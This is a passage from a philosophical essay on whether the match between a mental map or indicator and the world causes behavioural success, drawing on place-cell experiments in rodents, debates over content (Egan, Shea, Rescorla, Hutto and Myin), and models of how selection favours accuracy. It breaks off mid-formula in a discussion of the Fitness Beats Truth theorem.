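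The map's structure still counts as a cause of success under Woodward's basic test, which requires only some circumstances in which changing the map would change the outcome. Either maze provides them. An experimenter who always used the same maze would find a systematic relationship between the map's structure and the rat's meals. The argument shows that this relationship no longer holds when the maze changes, while the relationship between match and success still does.

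Some of the second relationship's stability is built in, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski acknowledge. A change in the maze cannot disrupt it because the maze helps to determine the value of X. But other changes can disrupt it, since a rat with a perfect map will still go hungry if another rat gets to the food first or the arm is blocked. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how reliably a match leads to success.

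### Whether the match is a further cause

The sceptic can now restate the reply about the ink and the bridge. Take the rat with the left map in the maze with food on the left. It goes left because of its map, and it finds food because that is where the food is. On this view, "match" is shorthand for the joint effect of the map and the maze, and adds nothing to the list of causes. In terms of screening off,

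P(food | map, maze, match) = P(food | map, maze)

This is correct, but only because the map and the maze together settle whether they match. Any full description screens off a less detailed one in the same way. The equation also has a counterpart that runs in the other direction:

P(food | match, map, maze) = P(food | match)

Once we know that the map matches the maze, knowing which map and which maze they are doesn't help us predict whether the rat eats. This could have been false. If the right arm were so steep that the rat gave up on one climb in five, a match would lead to food every time when the food was on the left, but only 80% of the time when it was on the right.

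So the match and the combination of map and maze screen each other off, and screening off alone cannot settle the dispute. Yablo's idea of proportionality favours the match, for the same reason that it favoured the contestant's mostly correct beliefs about snacks. The rat would also have found food if its map had shown food on the right and the food had been there, so "left map, food on the left" contains more detail than the outcome requires.

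The number of combinations of map and maze grows quickly as junctions are added, so a rule about matches saves more detail in larger mazes. With four junctions on the route, there are 16 possible maps and 16 possible arrangements of correct turns, or 256 combinations. The rat avoids every dead end in only 16 of them. The rule that each mismatched junction adds 20 seconds covers all 256 outcomes, although a sceptic could list them individually without using the word "match". An experimenter can also infer from the rule that correcting the map or rebuilding the maze to fit it would help a rat that keeps failing.

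A stricter version of the objection relies on one of Woodward's own conditions, that an intervention on one cause must leave the other causes unchanged. Every intervention on the match changes the map or the maze. If that disqualifies the match as a cause, it also disqualifies many ordinary causes. Heat flows through a wall because the rooms on either side differ in temperature, and nobody can change the difference without heating or cooling one of the rooms. Yet the flow is about the same whether the rooms are at 10 and 20 degrees or at 15 and 25. Most engineers would still explain the flow by the difference, although the difference is fully determined by the two temperatures.

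The comparison is limited because the two rooms exchange heat through the wall, while the rat's map and the maze affect each other only through the rat. The map affects which route the rat takes, and the rat eats if that route leads to food. A rat with the wrong map would still eat if an experimenter carried it to the correct arm. The match therefore causes success only to the extent that it makes the rat's behaviour suit the maze.

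The match between the map and the world does not have to be a separate event to pass a test for causation based on what would happen under interventions. The sceptic is right that it is not an event in addition to the rat turning and the food being there.

### Whether indicators do as well

Nirshberg and Shapiro accept that a match can affect success, but they deny that this gives maps any advantage over indicators. They argue partly against Gerard O'Brien, who held that structural correspondence gives content a causal role in behaviour itself. His example is the thermostat, in which the curvature of a metal strip varies with the temperature.

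To test this, Nirshberg and Shapiro imagine gluing the thermostat's strip to something that does not change shape with the temperature. The strip's curve would no longer correspond to the temperature, but it would affect the furnace just as the same curve in a working strip would. Similarly, if an experimenter stimulates a frog's fly-detecting cell when there is no fly, the frog still shoots out its tongue. Whether the vehicle is a map or an indicator, breaking its match with the world does not change the behaviour as long as the vehicle itself stays the same.

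They suggest that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski turned from behaviour to success because they saw this problem. This does help, because a thermostat whose strip is stuck in the curve for a cold room will keep the furnace running in a hot one, and so fail at its task. But the frog's cell passes the same test, because a frog that snaps when there is no fly gets nothing to eat. So if maps have a causal role because success depends on a match, indicators have one too.

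Nirshberg and Shapiro are right about this, because the two-by-two table would work equally well for a single cell that is on or off and a fly that is present or absent. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can still claim that correspondence causes success, though the claim now covers more cases than they wanted. But they can't use causal relevance to distinguish maps from indicators, so they need another way to do it.

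One of their proposals resembles Artiga's test with the cricket. They imagine a thermostat whose strip, at 33 degrees, has a shape closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34. The thermostat works normally as long as each shape switches the furnace correctly, so the relations among the shapes do not matter. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that such relations may exist but be hidden. They adapt an example from the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, in which a four-by-four sheet of cells represents a square because the active cells form a square. Someone could spread the same cells out in a single row. If the processes that use the cells still treated the same pairs as neighbours, the row would contain all the information about the square.

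The example works where something inside the system connects the cells that count as neighbours, as the wires did in the ticket machine. The scrambled thermostat has no such connections. Its shapes are ordered only in that the furnace responds to them in the right way, and Shea's conditions exclude relations of that kind.

Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that indicators are a simple kind of structural representation. Their main argument uses a series of springs in a weighing scale. The first spring stretches by a centimetre at each whole gram and does not move in between. The second stretches only at every second gram, the third at every fourth, and so on, up to a last spring that moves just once, when the load reaches 100 kilograms. The first spring's lengths correspond roughly to weights, and the last spring is a switch that indicates a heavy load. Each spring differs from its neighbour only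 in how finely it measures, so Nirshberg and Shapiro see no reason to deny that the last one also has a structural correspondence with weight.

A gradual series can still connect things that differ in important ways. If we rub out the dots on a map one at a time, we end up with a single dot, which shows no distances. Similarly, a spring with only two positions has none in between whose order could match an order among weights. Nirshberg and Shapiro do show that there is no sharp boundary, and that a coarse map can be hard to tell from a small set of indicators.

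Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also make a proposal about what controls the system. They compare two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other is new to the city and follows a satellite navigation device. Her surroundings still matter, but her decisions depend on the route the device has calculated from its stored map. She could also use the map at home to plan a trip she might never make.

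Gładziejewski and Miłkowski then imagine a system with no senses, whose internal process happens to unfold in step with changes outside. The system behaves appropriately, but since it cannot be reacting to the things it deals with, only the match between the two processes explains why it succeeds. They add that no real animal could live like this for long, because its errors would accumulate. They expect real systems to combine an internal model with sensory detectors that correct it.

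This distinction is more useful than the one about causal relevance because it suggests what researchers should look for in a brain. But offline control is not enough for success either. Nirshberg and Shapiro point out that a map of Madison, Wisconsin, helps a visitor only if she takes it to be a map of Madison, and that a bending strip inside a washing machine will not regulate the temperature of a room. A match affects success only in a system that is set up to use it. In Woodward's terms, the set-up belongs to the background circumstances. Nirshberg and Shapiro also note that a correspondence might explain success, but not by giving the vehicle content, and that this worry applies to both maps and indicators.

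### Place cells and replay

The rat's map in these arguments is supposed to be real. It depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports navigation and memory for events. Many neurons there, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in one location, called the cell's place field. Together, the fields of many cells cover the animal's surroundings, and a different environment produces a largely different pattern of firing. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski focus on relations among the cells, since how strongly two cells tend to fire together corresponds to how their place fields are related in space.

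Place cells also fire when the animal is outside their place fields. During sleep and pauses in activity, they can repeat the sequences in which they fired on an earlier run, which researchers call replay. Much of it happens during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of coordinated activity in the hippocampus. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski suggest that the rat may also rehearse possible routes in this way before choosing one. If so, it uses the map offline, and its choice will be good only if the sequence resembles a route it could take.

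Some evidence suggests that rats need this activity to learn. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* compared rats' progress on two identical navigation tasks they practised daily, and found that disrupting hippocampal activity during ripples impaired learning. But disruption removes whatever the cells are doing at that moment, so the experiment does not test whether the order of their firing matters, or whether learning depends on how well that order matches the maze.

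### Experiments that change the map

What place cells contribute is hard to test in a moving animal, because a cell's firing and the animal's location normally change together. De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells*, separated the two by studying sleeping mice. They put electrodes into the hippocampus, to record from single cells, and into the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres whose stimulation mice find rewarding. While a mouse explored an arena, the researchers identified one place cell and the part of the arena where it fired. The mouse then slept for an hour in its home cage, and each spike the equipment detected from that cell triggered a rewarding stimulation.

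When the five mice in this group returned to the arena after sleeping, they spent four to five times as long in the cell's place field as they had before. They also reached it sooner, although every trial began outside the field and the first began on the opposite side of the arena. The mice had been nowhere near the field while they slept. About 37% of the stimulations during slow-wave sleep came during ripples, which took up only 1.4% of total sleep, so replay may have driven much of the effect.

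Two other mice went through the same procedure with stimulation that turned out not to be rewarding, and they showed no preference for the place. This makes it less likely that electrical stimulation alone produced the result.

The study is small. The researchers excluded 30 of the 40 mice they implanted, mostly because they could not find a suitable cell. They did not assign mice to conditions at random, and they knew which condition each mouse was in. They report a P value of 0.043 for the increase, which means a result at least this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if the pairing had no effect. That figure comes from an approximation that works poorly for five animals. All five mice changed in the same direction, and the exact version of the test gives 2/2⁵, or about 6%.

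Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) object, in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, that the rewarding stimulation would have strengthened activity in any neurons across the brain that were active at the same time as the place cell.

If we accept the result, it is a clear case of a changed vehicle changing behaviour. But the place contained nothing rewarding when the mice went there. If their brains now represented it as a good place to be, their map was wrong but still guided their movements. The same thing happens in the boxes of the two-by-two table where the rat goes to an arm and finds nothing.

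The mice's preference also seemed to fade. Their behaviour on the first two trials after sleep was clearly different from before, but on the next two the differences were no longer statistically significant. De Lavilléon and colleagues say this is consistent with extinction, the weakening of a learned response that no longer brings a reward, but add that they did not test statistically whether the effect had declined. If it had, the experiment would show a false representation first guiding behaviour and then losing its influence because the behaviour failed.

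Robinson and colleagues changed the firing of place cells in mice performing a task. Each mouse, its head held still, ran along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, it had to stop in a particular zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. It failed if it licked more than ten times outside the zone or ran into the wall at the end. Before any stimulation, the mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

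The researchers recorded from about 600 neurons in each session and identified about 140 place cells. The neurons contained a protein that makes them fire in response to light, so the researchers could activate chosen cells with a laser. As the mouse passed the middle of the track, they spent one second activating cells whose fields lay in the reward zone in some sessions and near the start in others. This made part of the map fit the wrong place while the track stayed the same.

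| Cells activated halfway along the track | What the mice did |
|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | Licked more at the point of stimulation, too early for a reward |
| Start-zone place cells | Ran past the reward zone more often than in the reward-cell sessions |
| Neurons without place fields | Did not lick more than usual |

An average of only 15 reward-zone cells responded to the light, and the mice licked more when more of these cells responded. In the control sessions, the researchers activated more neurons, none of them place cells, so a general increase in brain activity does not explain the difference. Some untargeted cells above or below the imaged layer probably fired too, but the contrast between the reward-zone and start-zone sessions would be hard to explain without the targeted cells' spatial roles.

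The mice also failed more trials by licking in the wrong place in reward-cell sessions than in start-cell sessions. A mouse that licks halfway to the reward zone, as if it were already there, is like a traveller who has a good map but misjudges her position on it. These results are strong evidence that place cells help guide navigation, much stronger than the sleep study alone.

The stimulation experiment is weaker evidence that the match causes success. The track and the reward zone stayed where they were, so every change in the match was also a change in the map's physical structure. In the two-by-two table, this corresponds to comparing the two maps in one maze. A sceptic can explain the lack of reward without mentioning the match, by saying that the stimulation changed where the animals licked and that licking there earned nothing.

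The experiment also does not show that mice use place cells as a map in Shea's sense. Activity in reward-zone cells may simply promote licking, and activity in start-zone cells may simply promote running. In that case, each group would indicate where the mouse is, and relations among the cells would not matter. To rule this out, researchers would have to change those relations, such as the order in which the cells fire during replay, and see whether the mouse planned a different route.

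### Experiments that change the world

The other half of the test is to change the surroundings but not the map. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025) describes a task that comes close. Mice ran along a 450-centimetre virtual track and licked for sugar water in a hidden 50-centimetre zone. On day 3, the researchers moved the zone without changing how the track looked. They moved it to a third location on day 5 and back to the original one on day 7. On day 8, they moved it again and also switched to a new virtual environment.

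Just after the reward zone moves, a mouse has the same brain as before and sees the same track, but licking in the old place now brings no reward. Its expectation about the reward no longer matches the world, and nothing has happened yet to correct it. The task therefore provides the comparison that Robinson and colleagues did not make, in which the vehicle stays the same and the world changes.

Moving the reward zone changes the world without changing the mouse's map, but only briefly. The mouse soon notices that there is no sugar water where it expected some. On the first ten trials after a move, the equipment also delivered sugar water automatically in the new zone if the mouse failed to lick there. Both events can change the mouse's brain, and then the map is different as well as the world. The researchers moved the zone partly to see how hippocampal cells would change their firing in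 response. The move also left the layout of the track intact, so a cell whose field was two metres from the start could still correspond to that spot, but the mouse's expectation about where it would find sugar water was no longer correct.

None of these experiments set the degree of match to a series of chosen values, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's imagined experiment requires, and it seems that nobody has done so yet. The nearest result is a correlation that Robinson and colleagues found after the stimulation ended. Before stimulation, an unusually large number of place fields lay around the reward. Afterwards, many fields had shifted, including those of cells that the laser had not targeted. Across 41 sessions, the further the peak in the distribution of fields had moved from the reward zone, the more licking in that zone had declined.

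The relationship is weak, since the shift accounted for only 12% of the variation in licking (R² = 0.12). The researchers did not control how far the fields moved, so something else may have changed both the fields and the licking. A shift in where most fields lie also need not make the map less accurate, just as a road map can show one town in more detail than another and be correct about both.

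A direct test would change the map and the world separately in the same animals. Suppose that researchers could shift the firing of a mouse's place cells along a virtual track by *a* centimetres, and that they also moved the reward zone by *b* centimetres in the same direction. If success depends on the match, it should depend on the size of the difference

|*a* − *b*|

and hardly at all on *a* or *b* alone. A mouse with both shifted by 40 centimetres should then do about as well as a mouse with neither shifted. Shifting only one of them by 40 centimetres should do more harm than shifting it by 20. The mouse would also have to rely on its place cells and not on landmarks near the reward, because otherwise it could succeed in spite of a mismatched map.

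## Whether content explains anything that correspondence does not

If a mouse finds its reward only when its place cells and the reward zone have shifted by the same amount, its success depends on a correspondence between them. It may not follow that its success depends on content. A correspondence can fail without either side being wrong. A map of Devon does not match Norfolk, for example, but it is not a mistaken map of Norfolk. A representation with content can be wrong, so anyone who explains a failure by content has to say what made the representation wrong and what that error explains.

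Imagine a squirrel that buries hazelnuts under an oak. During the night a jay digs them up and hides them under a birch. In the morning the squirrel runs to the oak, digs and finds nothing. We can describe this without mentioning content:

- Vehicle: a pattern of connections in the squirrel's brain, which formed when it buried the nuts, steers it to the oak.
- Environment: the nuts are now under the birch.
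- History: on earlier mornings, patterns that formed in the same way steered the squirrel to places where it found food.

These facts seem to account for everything the squirrel did and for its hunger, but most people would also say it was wrong about where the nuts were. The pattern in its brain still perfectly matches the garden as it was the evening before. To call the squirrel wrong, we have to take the pattern to be about the garden this morning, and the match alone does not determine what the pattern is about.

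### From tracking to truth

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in books from 2013 and 2017, deny that simple states like the squirrel's are true or false. They accept that features of the world reliably cause such states, that the states dispose animals to act, and that natural selection preserved them for both reasons. They also accept that a correspondence between these states and the world explains successful behaviour. But they argue that a state can guide an animal to food without having the function of representing things as being a certain way. They call the difficulty of explaining how states that guide action could be true or false the hard problem of content. They conclude that the most basic minds have no content, and that minds with content depend on social practices.

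Covariation seems too weak to produce truth, and resemblance may be no better. Michael Rescorla, who defends content on other grounds, remarks that an animal's use of a structural correspondence is no obvious reason to think it has truth conditions (quoted in Mann and Pain, 2021, *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*).

Mann and Pain agree that covariation does not amount to content, but they argue that teleosemantics does not rely on covariation alone. They draw on Millikan's view that the receiver's function determines what a signal should correspond to. Her example of honeybee dances shows how this differs from correlation. A correlation is measured over many dances and many patches of flowers, so we cannot tell from a correlation of 0.9 whether any particular dance is wrong. The function supplies a rule for each dance. If a bee dances at 40 degrees to the right of vertical,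 her nestmates will find nectar in the way their ancestors did only if there is some 40 degrees to the right of the sun. If the nectar is at 70 degrees, this dance is false, however reliable dances are in general.

The same reasoning applies to the squirrel, if the system that controls its digging receives signals from its memory. Digging has fed squirrels when food was at the chosen spot at the time. So on this account, the pattern is about the garden this morning, and it is false.

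Hutto and Myin also require that a state represent its object in a particular way. A person can believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. Hutto and Myin argue that natural selection cannot account for such differences, because an explanation by selection works equally well however we describe the object. If eating hazelnuts helped the squirrel's ancestors, then eating the seeds of *Corylus avellana* did too, because they are the same food. Mann and Pain reply that a theory of content does not have to meet this requirement, since Millikan explains the puzzles about Venus without it.

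They seem to be right about squirrels, at least, because the failed dig doesn't depend on how the squirrel thinks of a nut. The remaining dispute is smaller than it first appears, because Hutto and Myin already allow that a tracking state can fail to do its job. They can therefore say that the squirrel's state failed and explain why, while refusing only to call it false. Their refusal matters to anyone who wants to know how human belief arose, but it doesn't weaken the explanation of the squirrel's hunger.

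### Content as a gloss on the mathematics

Even if the squirrel's state is false, its falsity might explain nothing. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, argues that content is something theorists add to an explanation that is already complete. One of her examples is a theory of how people reach for things, due to Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. The brain works out where the hand is and where the target is, and subtracts one position from the other:

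difference = position of target − position of hand

If a cup is 30 centimetres to the right and 40 ahead, and the hand is 10 to the right and 15 ahead, the hand has to move 20 to the right and 25 forward to reach it. A further computation turns this difference into changes in joint angles. Egan points out that a sailor could use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure, if she knew the distance and direction from her home port to both the treasure and her ship.

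Egan accepts that the theory includes mathematical content, which here is the positions and their difference, taken as mathematical objects. She calls content about hands, cups and treasure "cognitive content". She considers it only a gloss, which shows readers how the mathematics explains what they first asked about, such as how people pick up a cup.

She illustrates the difference with Visua, an imaginary mechanism that computes depth from the disparity between points in the retinal image. On Earth, its states correlate with the edges of objects. On a version of Twin Earth where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, which helps the creatures there see what is around them. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the theorist writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth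 fall because readers need an appendix explaining how edgedows relate to edges. The mathematics is the same in every edition, and the theorist chooses the content to suit the readers.

The choice of which content to assign is not completely free. Egan says in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that nobody could justify interpreting a mechanism's states as representing share prices if those states did not track the market. She also includes facts about the environment in the theory itself, among them the reliable links between internal states and things outside the system. She holds that the theory is then enough to explain why a system usually succeeds and sometimes fails.

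On this view, the squirrel's brain computes a route to a position, the nuts are no longer there, and that is the full explanation. Adding that the squirrel thought the nuts were under the oak is a quick way of telling someone which facts matter. Egan's argument is persuasive against the idea that content is an extra ingredient, but it does not count against correspondence, because her own explanation includes the relation between internal states and the world.

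### Cells for the shape of a face

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standard and argues that content sometimes meets it. The standard requires scientists to distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change of content would change the system. It also requires the content to be fixed by a natural relation rather than by researchers' convenience.

Heemskerk's example is a study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, published in 2017. They marked landmarks on photographs of 200 faces and summarised how the faces differed in 50 numbers. Of these, 25 described shape, such as the height of the eyes, and 25 described appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each face cell in the monkeys' brains had its own set of 50 weights, and its response depended on the dot product of the weights *w* and the face's numbers *f*:

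w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₀f₅₀

Suppose, for simplicity, that two numbers describe a face, 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with weights of 2 and 0 gives 6, and a cell with weights of 0 and 2 gives 10. Both compute a dot product, but the first responds to shape and the second to appearance. Chang and Tsao distinguished two types of cell by this difference. They could not have used location either, since both types occurred in the same regions. Heemskerk concludes that they were distinguishing the cells by content.

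Egan could answer that the weights differ, so the cells do compute different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights, and that we can learn nothing about face recognition from them until we know which features of a face the numbers describe. This is true, but Egan already allows links between internal states and outside things into her theory. Heemskerk also replies that there are too many such links. Faces usually appear with hands, so a face cell's activity also correlates with the presence of hands, although hands play no part in recognising faces.

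On Heemskerk's account, content is narrower than correspondence because it includes only what the cells can pick up and later parts of the brain can read from them. A neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, so that an experimenter can tell the colours apart from its firing. But if the neurons it connects to treat every rate above 50 as 50, the animal cannot, and the difference is not part of what the neuron represents to the rest of the brain.

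This improves on counting every correlation, but it is less clear that it rescues content from Egan. Egan could add what later neurons read to her list of causal facts and still call talk of content a gloss. Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat but each gives off its own sound, and that the shape cells come to respond to the sounds. The monkeys then either can no longer recognise faces or do so by a different computation, so the change of content has changed the system. But the cells' inputs have changed as well as their content. Heemskerk's example does not address the case of Visua, where the content changes from edges to shadows while the machinery stays the same. The macaque evidence is also incomplete, because although Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, it is still a hypothesis that the brain reads the cells in the same way.

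### What misrepresentation explains

Shea grants that a causal account of any system can leave out content, but he denies that content therefore explains nothing. On his theory, a system has a task that selection, learning or survival has stabilised, and a state's content is constituted by the relations to the world that the system exploits and that explain its success at that task. So it is no coincidence that accurate states lead to success and inaccurate ones to failure. For example, a monkey that has learned to pick the fuller of two buckets has a separate neural register for the number of objects in each. If a register misrepresents that number, the monkey may pick the wrong bucket, and the misrepresentation explains why.

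Shea compares this with a rifle, whose firing pin moves only when the trigger does, and always with the same result. Saying that the pin represents a finger on the trigger and instructs the cartridge to fire would just relabel each step of the mechanical explanation. In an animal, many different stimuli can lead to the same internal state, and that state can lead to many different movements, which Shea calls bridging. He compares a rat's limb movements to the thumb movements of a teenager playing a game on a phone, which make no sense to anyone who can't see the screen.

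The squirrel is another example of bridging. It might approach the oak from the fence, the shed or the roof, seeing different things and making different leaps each time. A description limited to the squirrel's body would treat these as three unrelated episodes. But in all three, the squirrel is going to where it remembers the nuts being, and it will go hungry because they are not there.

This is a good reply to someone who describes only what happens inside the squirrel and at its surface, but it does not yet answer someone who explains the failure by the mismatch between the memory and the garden, since that mismatch is also the same on all three approaches. Shea replies that correspondence, function and reliable success tend to occur together because selection and learning produce all of them. A researcher who finds this combination can infer a good deal else about the system, and would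 miss this by citing each property separately. Shea thinks an opponent who accepts the combination but refuses to call it representation is arguing only about a label. He also rejects Egan's claim that content is merely a gloss, because a system's surroundings are as much a fact about it as its wiring and so can help to fix its content.

Calling something a misrepresentation also identifies what went wrong. Two other squirrels might go hungry for different reasons. One remembers correctly where its nuts are but finds the ground frozen, and the other digs up its nuts but loses them to a rat. A more accurate memory would have fed the original squirrel but not these two. Someone who talks only of correspondence can draw the same distinction, but only by specifying that the memory must match this morning's garden and giving a reason for choosing that match. The reason will be that matches of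 this kind explain why squirrels have found food. That explanation contains everything Shea means by content, so his notion of content adds a target and a standard of success to bare correspondence, but no further cause.

### Changing what a computation is about

So far content has helped to explain only why the squirrel failed. Rescorla thinks content can also affect what a system does. Many philosophers, however, hold that a computation responds to the form of its symbols and not to their meaning, which is why Fodor called the mind a "syntactic engine." Content would then be like the car's shadow described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. The shadow moves along the road in a regular way, but its position at one moment does not influence its position at the next.

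Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, rejects this picture of computation and uses interventions to decide what is relevant. He explains the idea in an interview, 3:16's *Bayesian Models*. An ordinary computer's symbols have only the content that people assign to them, and changing that content makes no difference to the computation. If we decide that a number on the screen now stands for sheep instead of pounds, the computer runs as before. But the content of a person's thoughts comes partly from how they work in her thinking and partly from her dealings with the world, not from anyone assigning it. If someone manipulated her into wanting orange juice instead of water, she would have a different mental representation and would behave differently. Since some interventions on content change what she does, Rescorla concludes that content is causally relevant,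 even though it depends partly on her surroundings.

Similarly, if an experimenter could make the squirrel remember burying its nuts under the birch, it would dig there. By Rescorla's argument, the content of the memory therefore helps explain why the squirrel went to the oak. The argument does not extend to the memory's accuracy, because the jay changed that without changing the memory's content or where the squirrel went.

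But the experimenter has also changed the squirrel's brain, and in the Twin Earth case, where only the content differs, the movements are the same. Rescorla says that his paper answers the objections from Twin Earth and from the exclusion argument. He also holds that representing water is part of what makes a thought about water the mental representation it is, so there may be no meaningless symbol that could cause the behavior instead of the content. But the neurons could still be the cause. Rescorla's examples show that content is relevant by Woodward's test, but not that it makes a difference when the state of the brain is held fixed.

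### When there is no fact about the content

All these explanations become weaker if a state's content is indeterminate. Suppose the squirrel reburies its nuts under the oak each evening for ten days, and the jay moves them on three of those nights. The squirrel's memory might represent where the nuts are now, or only where it left them.

| Content of the memory | Mornings when it is accurate | Meals on those mornings | Meals on the other mornings |
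|---|---|---|---|
| "The nuts are under the oak" | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| "I left the nuts under the oak" | 10 | 7 | – |

If the memory has the first content, it is accurate on the seven mornings when the squirrel eats and inaccurate on the three when it doesn't. If it has the second, it is accurate every morning, so inaccuracy cannot explain the three failures. If there is no fact about which content the memory has, there is no fact about whether the squirrel went hungry because its memory misrepresented the garden. But whichever content we choose, the memory matches the garden on seven mornings and fails to match it on three. Indeterminacy about content therefore weakens the explanation by content but not the explanation by correspondence.

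Egan argues that a theory that does not determine exactly what a state represents cannot determine when it misrepresents. She thinks theorists decide what a state represents according to what they want to explain. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment will say that the frog's visual state represents flies, while someone who studies how its eyes work may say that it represents small dark moving things. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its visual state therefore misrepresents the pellet on the first description but not on the second. Egan can accept this because she regards content as a gloss. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks that misrepresentation makes the frog go hungry, because whether the frog goes hungry does not depend on what a theorist wants to explain.

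Shea can choose between the squirrel's two contents by asking what explains its earlier meals. The explanation is that its memory matched the garden when it dug, which favours "the nuts are under the oak". This method may not settle whether the content is "nuts" or "food", but Heemskerk argues that content needs to be only as determinate as the explanation requires. Several mathematical functions usually fit the behaviour of the same neurons, and nobody concludes that the mathematics explains nothing. If the jay leaves an empty hole under the oak, "there are nuts here" and "there is food here" are both false, and the falsity of either would explain the squirrel's failure. The difference would matter only if the jay left something else to eat, because the squirrel would then get a meal even though only "there is food here" was true.

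## When selection for success favours accuracy

A squirrel that remembers correctly where its nuts are will usually eat better than one that misremembers. But natural selection preserves squirrels that survive and breed, whether or not they are right, and some mistakes barely affect either survival or breeding. So whether selection favours accuracy depends on how much different mistakes harm an animal's chances of surviving and breeding, and how often it has the chance to make them.

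### A useful detector that is often wrong

Suppose a vole feeds in a meadow where a hawk is nearby 10% of the time. Running for cover lowers the vole's fitness by 1 unit, because it stops eating. Staying in the open when a hawk is nearby lowers it by 100 units on average. The vole runs whenever a certain nerve cell switches on. In some voles this cell is detector A, which switches on 90% of the time when a hawk is nearby and 5% when one is not. In others it is detector B, which switches on 99% of the time when a hawk is nearby and 30% when one is not.

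If *h* is the chance that the cell comes on when there is a hawk, and *f* the chance that it comes on when there is none, the average cost is

0.1 × (1 − *h*) × 100 + (0.1 × *h* + 0.9 × *f*) × 1

The part before the plus sign comes from hawks the vole misses, and the rest comes from running. The table also includes two voles without a detector.

| Vole | How often it is right about the hawk | Average cost |
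|---|---|---|
| Never runs | 90% | 10 |
| Has detector A | 94.5% | 1.135 |
| Has detector B | 72.9% | 0.469 |
| Always runs | 10% | 1 |

Detector A is right much more often than B, but the vole loses more than twice as much with A. A vole with A does slightly worse than one that always runs. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hawk is above 1%, and when A is off, the chance is still about 1.2%. When B is off, the chance is below 0.2%, so the vole does better to keep eating.

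Selection can therefore favour the less accurate detector. But B is useful only because it correlates with hawks. If a cell came on at random 36.9% of the time, as often as B does, the vole would lose about 6.7 units. With any cell uncorrelated with hawks, the vole can't lose less than 1 unit, which is what it loses by always running. In Sober's terms, there is selection for B's correlation with hawks, but not for being right as often as possible.

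B's accuracy also depends on its content. If the cell's activity means that there is a hawk, it is false 73% of the times it occurs. If it means that the chance of a hawk is above 1%, it is always true. Millikan's theory supports the first reading, because running has helped voles only when there was a hawk.

Errors of degree can be useful too. A commenter at Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives more often as a result. The commenter adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which systematic errors in human spatial vision help people tell things apart. Such errors need not destroy a structural correspondence. If Peacocke's animal sees every distance as a third shorter than it is, it can still tell which of two predators is closer.

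### Why the environment has to vary

Detector B shows selection for a correlation. Selection for a match between a map and the world is harder to identify. Suppose some rats inherit a map showing food in the left arm of a maze, others inherit a map showing it in the right arm, and the food is always on the left for thousands of generations. The rats with the left map replace the others. Was there selection for the map's structure or for its match with the maze?

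Sober could separate size from colour by painting a small ball pink. In the rats' history, a map's structure never varied independently of whether it matched the maze, because the food was always on the left, so every left map matched and no right map did.

Suppose that the food is on the left on a fraction *q* of days and on the right on the rest. Another kind of rat checks the maze each morning and changes its map to fit, which uses the energy from a tenth of a meal. It averages a net 0.9 meals a day, while a rat with a fixed left map averages *q*. The rats that check will therefore take over if the food is on the right more than one day in ten, but the fixed map is better if the food is there less often than that.

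No particular map can explain the rats' success, because they have a left map on some days and a right map on others. But all their maps match the maze, so in a varying environment there can be selection for a way of making maps that match. The variation must also be slow enough for the rats to keep up. If the food moved again between the check and the meal, checking would be a waste of effort.

### Fitness Beats Truth

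Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, reach a much more sceptical conclusion than the vole example supports. One of them, the psychologist Donald Hoffman, compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen, which help us use the computer but look nothing like its circuits. He calls this the interface theory of perception. The paper supports it with a theorem about two strategies competing in an evolutionary game.

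In the game, an animal chooses between several options, such as foods. It cannot observe directly what state of the world, *w*, lies behind each option. It has only a sensory state, *x*, such as seeing red or green. Each state of the world has a fitness value, *f*(*w*), for the animal. Both strategies use the same sensory states, and both use the correct probability of each state of the world given what the animal senses. They differ in what they do with it:

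- An animal with the Truth strategy works out the single most probable state of the world for each sensory state, and chooses the option for which that state has the highest fitness value.
- An animal with the Fitness-only strategy works out the average fitness for each sensory state, *F*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*w*) × P(*w* | *x*), and chooses the option with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods. The colours here stand for their two sensory states.

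| Food | Share of all food | Chance that it looks red | Chance that it looks green | Fitness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

A red item is most probably food 2, and a green item is most probably food 3. An animal with the Truth strategy therefore prefers red, since food 2 is worth 4 and food 3 is worth 3. But one green item in five is the very nourishing food 1, compared with one red item in 13. On average, green is worth 6.6 and red only 5, so an animal with the Fitness-only strategy chooses green and does better.

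The theorem generalises this. Across all possible fitness values and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so eventually drives it to extinction in a large population, is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

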